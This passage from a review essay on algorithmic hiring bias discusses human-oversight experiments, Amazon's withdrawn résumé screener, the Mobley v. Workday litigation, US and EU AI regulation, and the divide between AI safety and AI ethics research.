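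Ben Green and the economists gave much the same advice for different reasons. Green's was that injustice often comes from how institutions respond to an accurate prediction, while the economists' was that a less accurate prediction wastes information.

The result has limits, some of which the paper points out. It assumes that the model predicts the right outcome. In the simple version of the health-care case, where care for group B always costs 30% less, lowering B's cut-off from \$7,000 to \$4,900 would solve the problem. But real patients who cannot get transport or time off work may have the lowest costs of all. A lower cut-off for their group would still miss many of them, so the model needs to predict a better label than cost.

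The result also assumes one fair-minded planner controls the rule, though in practice a firm with other aims often controls it. Separate cut-offs explicitly treat people differently by group, as Huq's higher threshold for Black suspects does, and the white defendant's complaint applies here too. The proof shows how to pursue a fairer distribution efficiently, but it assumes the planner is entitled to pursue one.

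Chatbots make the economists' advice harder to apply. When an employer asks a chatbot whether to interview an applicant, the answer combines a prediction with a decision rule. To separate them, the employer would have to ask only for a prediction, such as the chance that the applicant will stay for a year, and then set the rule for who gets an interview.

### Adding a human reviewer

Employers often answer worries about biased software by promising that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants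 were paying attention. Because participants had to pick three, those who rejected the fifth candidate had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, so they could set how biased it was. The table gives the results for well-paid, high-status jobs.

| AI's advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | Participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
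| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people treated the groups alike. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted a little only when the bias was extreme. Even people who called the advice poor largely followed it. Taking an Implicit Association Test first seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

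The experiment's design made the AI's advice easy to follow. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following it, and they had little time to decide. Most also had little or no hiring experience. The experiment shows how biased advice affects choices between similar candidates, which are common in hiring, but it does not show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice.

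In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI. A second had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate.

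Despite the warning, people followed the discriminatory model as readily as others followed the fair one. Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to change the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, because people kept acting on their own preferences.

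In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the European Commission's research service, concludes that human oversight is not enough by itself. It recommends that organisations monitor the results of decisions and give reviewers data on their own biases.

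Evidence from a working recruitment service is more favourable. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A model suggested 100 people for each vacancy from a database of CVs. Recruiters could search the database themselves, with or without looking at the suggestions first. The researchers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the model's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the suggestions and 0.85 for those who looked at them first.

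Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the model, often according to how hard the vacancy was to fill, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kind of vacancy. A better comparison uses only the vacancies where they did look. There, the model's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, and the people whom recruiters eventually contacted had a ratio of 0.85. The recruiters clearly changed the outcome. Whether they made it fairer is less certain, because the ratio takes no account of how well each person suited the job. (Kaya works for Jobindex.)

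Unlike reviewers in the experiments, the Danish recruiters could find candidates whom the model had not suggested. The ratio was 0.79 among people they contacted from the model's list and 0.88 among those they found by searching afterwards. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason, but the results suggest that an employer who wants a real check should let reviewers do some of the work independently instead of asking them to approve a list.

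### Withdrawing the system

The best-known case of withdrawal is Amazon's résumé screener. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, traces its history through the accounts of five people who knew the project. Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

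By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool treated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. It favoured résumés with verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the particular terms it had found, but nobody could guarantee that other terms would not have the same effect, which is the proxy problem again. By early 2017 executives had lost hope and disbanded the team. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

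Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, argues that companies make a mistake when they scrap a biased model and go back to human judgement. In Logg's view, the bias came from people, so removing the model leaves the bias in place and makes it harder to see. Logg argues that companies should use the model to find the bias instead. For example, if certain verbs helped men to get hired, Amazon could hide those verbs from its recruiters.

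Logg is right that abandoning a model does not help the applicants whom people then judge. But the argument assumes that Amazon's models had learned from past hiring decisions, and Dastin reports that they learned from the résumés that people submitted. If so, the preference for "executed" may show only that most applicants were men and that men wrote this way, whatever the recruiters thought. A model's preferences can help an organisation find its own biases only if people there know what data the model learned from. There was also a simpler reason to stop using the tool, which often recommended unqualified people and, according to Dastin's sources, produced almost random results.

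That second fault matters to people who think some systems should not be used even if they are unbiased. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) argue that organisations should check whether a predictive tool can measure what it is supposed to measure before they build it. The balloon-popping game could fail this test even if it treated every group alike. Narayanan's objection to jailing people for crimes they might commit goes further, because it would apply even if the predictions were accurate and unbiased.

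Logg asks critics of an imperfect algorithm to consider how well a person would do instead. This comparison is reasonable when somebody has to make the prediction anyway. A hospital with 100 places in a programme must choose patients somehow, so a flawed tool may be better than the alternative. But no employer has to judge people by how they play a balloon game, and a court can decline to detain people on the basis of a forecast. In such cases, an organisation can withdraw the system without leaving a person to make the same prediction less accurately.

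### Where the views agree and where they conflict

People with different views could all reject the balloon game without first settling their dispute. Those who hold the alignment view would object that the score is a poor proxy for doing the job. Those who hold the institutional view would object that the game covers up a hiring process that does not work. Those who worry about scale would add that one bad score can follow an applicant to many employers, as it could at pymetrics.

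The views do conflict over whether a model should know an applicant's sex or race. If bias is learned prejudice, hiding this information seems an obvious precaution. Rambachan and colleagues would keep it whenever it improves the predictions and correct the distribution afterwards. In the experiment with Italian and German professionals, the lending model's accuracy fell from 92% to 85% without gender and nationality, although the researchers had only 528 people's data and no separate test set, so these figures may be unreliable. A bank's choice between these approaches depends partly on whether it thinks a person is wronged when her sex counts against her in a prediction that is correct on average.

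Standardisation is another point of conflict. Institutions often respond to prejudiced discretion by adopting a common rule, and the easiest way to spread a corrected model is to have everyone use it. Creel and Hellman's proposal to pick at random among equally accurate models would make decisions less uniform. Requiring every model to pass the same checks would partly reconcile the two aims, but two equally good applicants might still get different answers on the same day, which common rules were meant to help prevent.

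## What each view implies for law and for research

A legislature can leave the matter to existing discrimination law if it thinks a biased model does what a biased recruiter does, but it has a reason to write new rules if it thinks automation has changed the problem. The United States has tried both approaches.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 in the morning and received a rejection within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He also alleged that its tools incorporated pymetrics.

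In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the federal District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed, though Workday argued that the employment statutes did not cover it because it only sold software. The statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that if companies leave it to Workday to reject applicants or advance them to interview, Workday can be their agent and can itself be liable. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes an automated agent from a human one. In an earlier case, a court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men larger payments. The administrator was liable because of the job the employer had delegated to it, not because of how it calculated the payments.

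At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly sells employers a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Workday thought lawmakers should fix any such gap, but Lin replied that Congress had already done so by including agents.

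The ruling treats machine bias as ordinary discrimination. Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a case. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate, but allowed his claims of disparate impact to proceed.

According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim in May 2025. In June 2026 she let Mobley's side argue that the software uses signs of disability, such as employment gaps, as proxies for it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". Even if true, that would not settle the matter, because an employment gap can be both a fact about someone's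 qualifications and a sign of illness, as Johnson's proxy problem explains.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of these people. Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on, and applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had done so as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected, whether or not the employer used AI.

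Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. This is a more serious difficulty, but the plaintiffs could test the software itself without knowing applicants' ages, by changing only the graduation dates on applications, as Bone and colleagues did. They would need working copies of the versions of Workday's tools that employers used over the six years in dispute. Companies may not have kept such copies, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned.

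Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Existing law has so far been adequate for deciding who can be liable. Proving discrimination is harder, partly for reasons central to the fourth view. Applicants cannot see whether a model scored them, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. But that scale could also help the plaintiffs, because one successful case against a vendor could change hiring at many employers.

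### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims like those that survived in Mobley's case. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statutes, told the court that Workday could be liable, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

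An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people like Mobley can still sue. But they have to suspect discrimination first, and experts cited by Claims Journal think there are few lawsuits partly because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI. A regulator can investigate before any applicant suspects discrimination.

The retreat matters more when a model makes the decision than when a person does, because a prejudiced manager may leave an incriminating email, while a model has no intentions to prove. If only intentional discrimination counted, a plaintiff would need evidence that the people who built or chose the model intended to discriminate, and most of the cases that the institutional and alignment views describe would be lawful. Someone who thinks existing law is enough for AI is therefore relying on a part of it that the government no longer wants to enforce.

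### Rules written for automated decisions

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary and notify applicants, but the law sets no score that a tool must reach. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalty at up to \$1,500 per violation per day.

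Few employers appear to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so the other employers may not have been breaking it. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

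Even with full compliance, the audits would not cover age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley sued. A tool that scores people at random could also pass them, a point Narayanan makes about bias audits in general.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was more ambitious. It aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), and required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act in April 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it the next month, before it took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

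Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks Colorado for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The state's attorney general has promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a focus poorly suited to bias in software, which is seldom intentional. The draft rules call for "meaningful human review" of decisions, but people in the experiments by Wilson and by Gaudeul largely reproduced the AI's bias.

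In Connecticut, by contrast, employers have not been allowed since 1 October 2026 to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills. Although this law is new and mentions AI, it is based on the view that machine bias is ordinary discrimination.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems used for hiring, among other purposes, as high-risk. Developers must check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The act also lets developers process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

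Colorado and the EU have both postponed their most demanding rules. New York City's law has been in force longer but requires much less.

### Frontier-AI laws

Other recent laws cover the most capable general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than \$1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements.

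Neither law was written to address discrimination. If a language model wrongly rejected a million older job applicants, the total loss would be enormous, but it would be spread over many small decisions and would not count as one of the listed incidents. The applicants would have to rely on employment law.

Companies' own safety frameworks make much the same distinction. Silva and Oduro (2026) write in *Whose Safety?* that most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. The paper names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

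American lawmakers have treated bias and catastrophic misalignment as separate problems. The EU addressed both in one act, but put the duties for high-risk uses and those for the most capable general models in different chapters.

The difference between laws against discrimination and laws against catastrophe is weak evidence that the problems differ in nature. A discrimination law can work after the fact, because rejected applicants can still sue and their cases can be compared, while a catastrophe law has to work before the first case. The two kinds of law also use some of the same tools. New York City's published audits and California's incident reports are both meant to give outsiders information that a company has about its system.

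### Two research communities

Researchers have similarly divided the subject into two fields. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that no one is accountable for, while AI safety studies how to understand, align and control highly capable systems. If bias is a value-alignment problem, we would expect the two fields to work together.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. A paper that matched terms from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and any other paper counted as mixed. They then linked authors who had written papers together,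 leaving out anyone with just one paper.

Researchers who studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields.

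That last figure is less striking than it looks, because the share is still 52.9% with random labels. Any network with a few very prolific authors would show something similar. Specialists mostly co-author within their own field, but the paper counts 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both fields. Co-authorship also does not show which researchers read each other's work.

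Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analyzed the content of 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields. A score of 3 or more counted as high.

| Relation to the other field | Engagement | Combination | Papers |
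|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence, with the two agendas side by side | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to engage with the other field. The 59 bridging papers mostly connected the two fields through the question of whose values a system should follow. None of them dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that didn't engage with the other field. Bridging papers mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than the rest but worked on methods for reducing it less often, although these differences could be due to chance.

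The ratings are rough. At first the researchers' scores agreed only modestly with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores. But 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never mentioned the other field, so the main result probably does not depend on fine judgements.

### Race in safety research

Silva and Oduro asked whether safety research deals with racial harm. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. This produced a set of 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities.

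The researchers classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced systems. They therefore caution that their finding that race research falls under ethics is "partly true by construction".

They offer three checks. The weakest is the count of eight, which depends on the definitions, because a paper mainly about racial bias would usually have been removed from the safety group before anyone counted. The second is that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, described the harm in the language of safety. The third is that 55% of those 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers.

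Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as humanity in general. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. Many safety researchers would answer that extinction is worse than discrimination because nobody could recover from it. But that doesn't explain most of what the field publishes. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or alignment training, all of which can also be used to study racial bias.

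### Merging the fields or sharing methods

Some ethics researchers fear that bias will be neglected if it becomes a topic within AI safety. One version of this fear, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that speculative disasters take money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. They contrast it with a complaint from engineers that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system.

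Publication counts do not show a decline in research on bias. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers that Silva and Oduro examined. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of a growing total, so their number nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213 a year. Papers that focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year. These counts do not measure funding or political attention.

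The stronger reason for concern is the kind of evidence each field uses. The table gives the share of papers in Silva and Oduro's study that used each kind.

| Evidence | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Internal workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The studies of the health-care tool and of pymetrics both depended on records from real use. A safety field that judged research mainly by automated tests would give such studies little weight. People who hold the institutional view therefore have good reason to resist merging bias research with safety research on the safety field's terms. Testing a model alone would not show, for example, what judges in Kentucky did with their risk scores.

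The same table gives some reason to hope that the two fields can share methods. Ethics research rarely uses techniques that look inside models, yet Karvonen and Marks used them to reduce racial gaps in models' hiring decisions. Roytburg and Miller suggest using such techniques in audits, and using public consultation methods from ethics to decide which values a system should follow. They also propose benchmarks that test resistance to misuse and fairness between groups together. To be useful, the fairness part would have to include indirect questions, like those on which the aligned Llama model did badly.

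For this, researchers in each field only need to check their work for effects that the other field studies, even if they don't agree that bias and loss of control are one problem. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxic-language filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English, but the papers presented these findings as ethics research. A safety team that doesn't read ethics research could make a model worse for those speakers even as the model improves on the team's own tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other and whom this harms.
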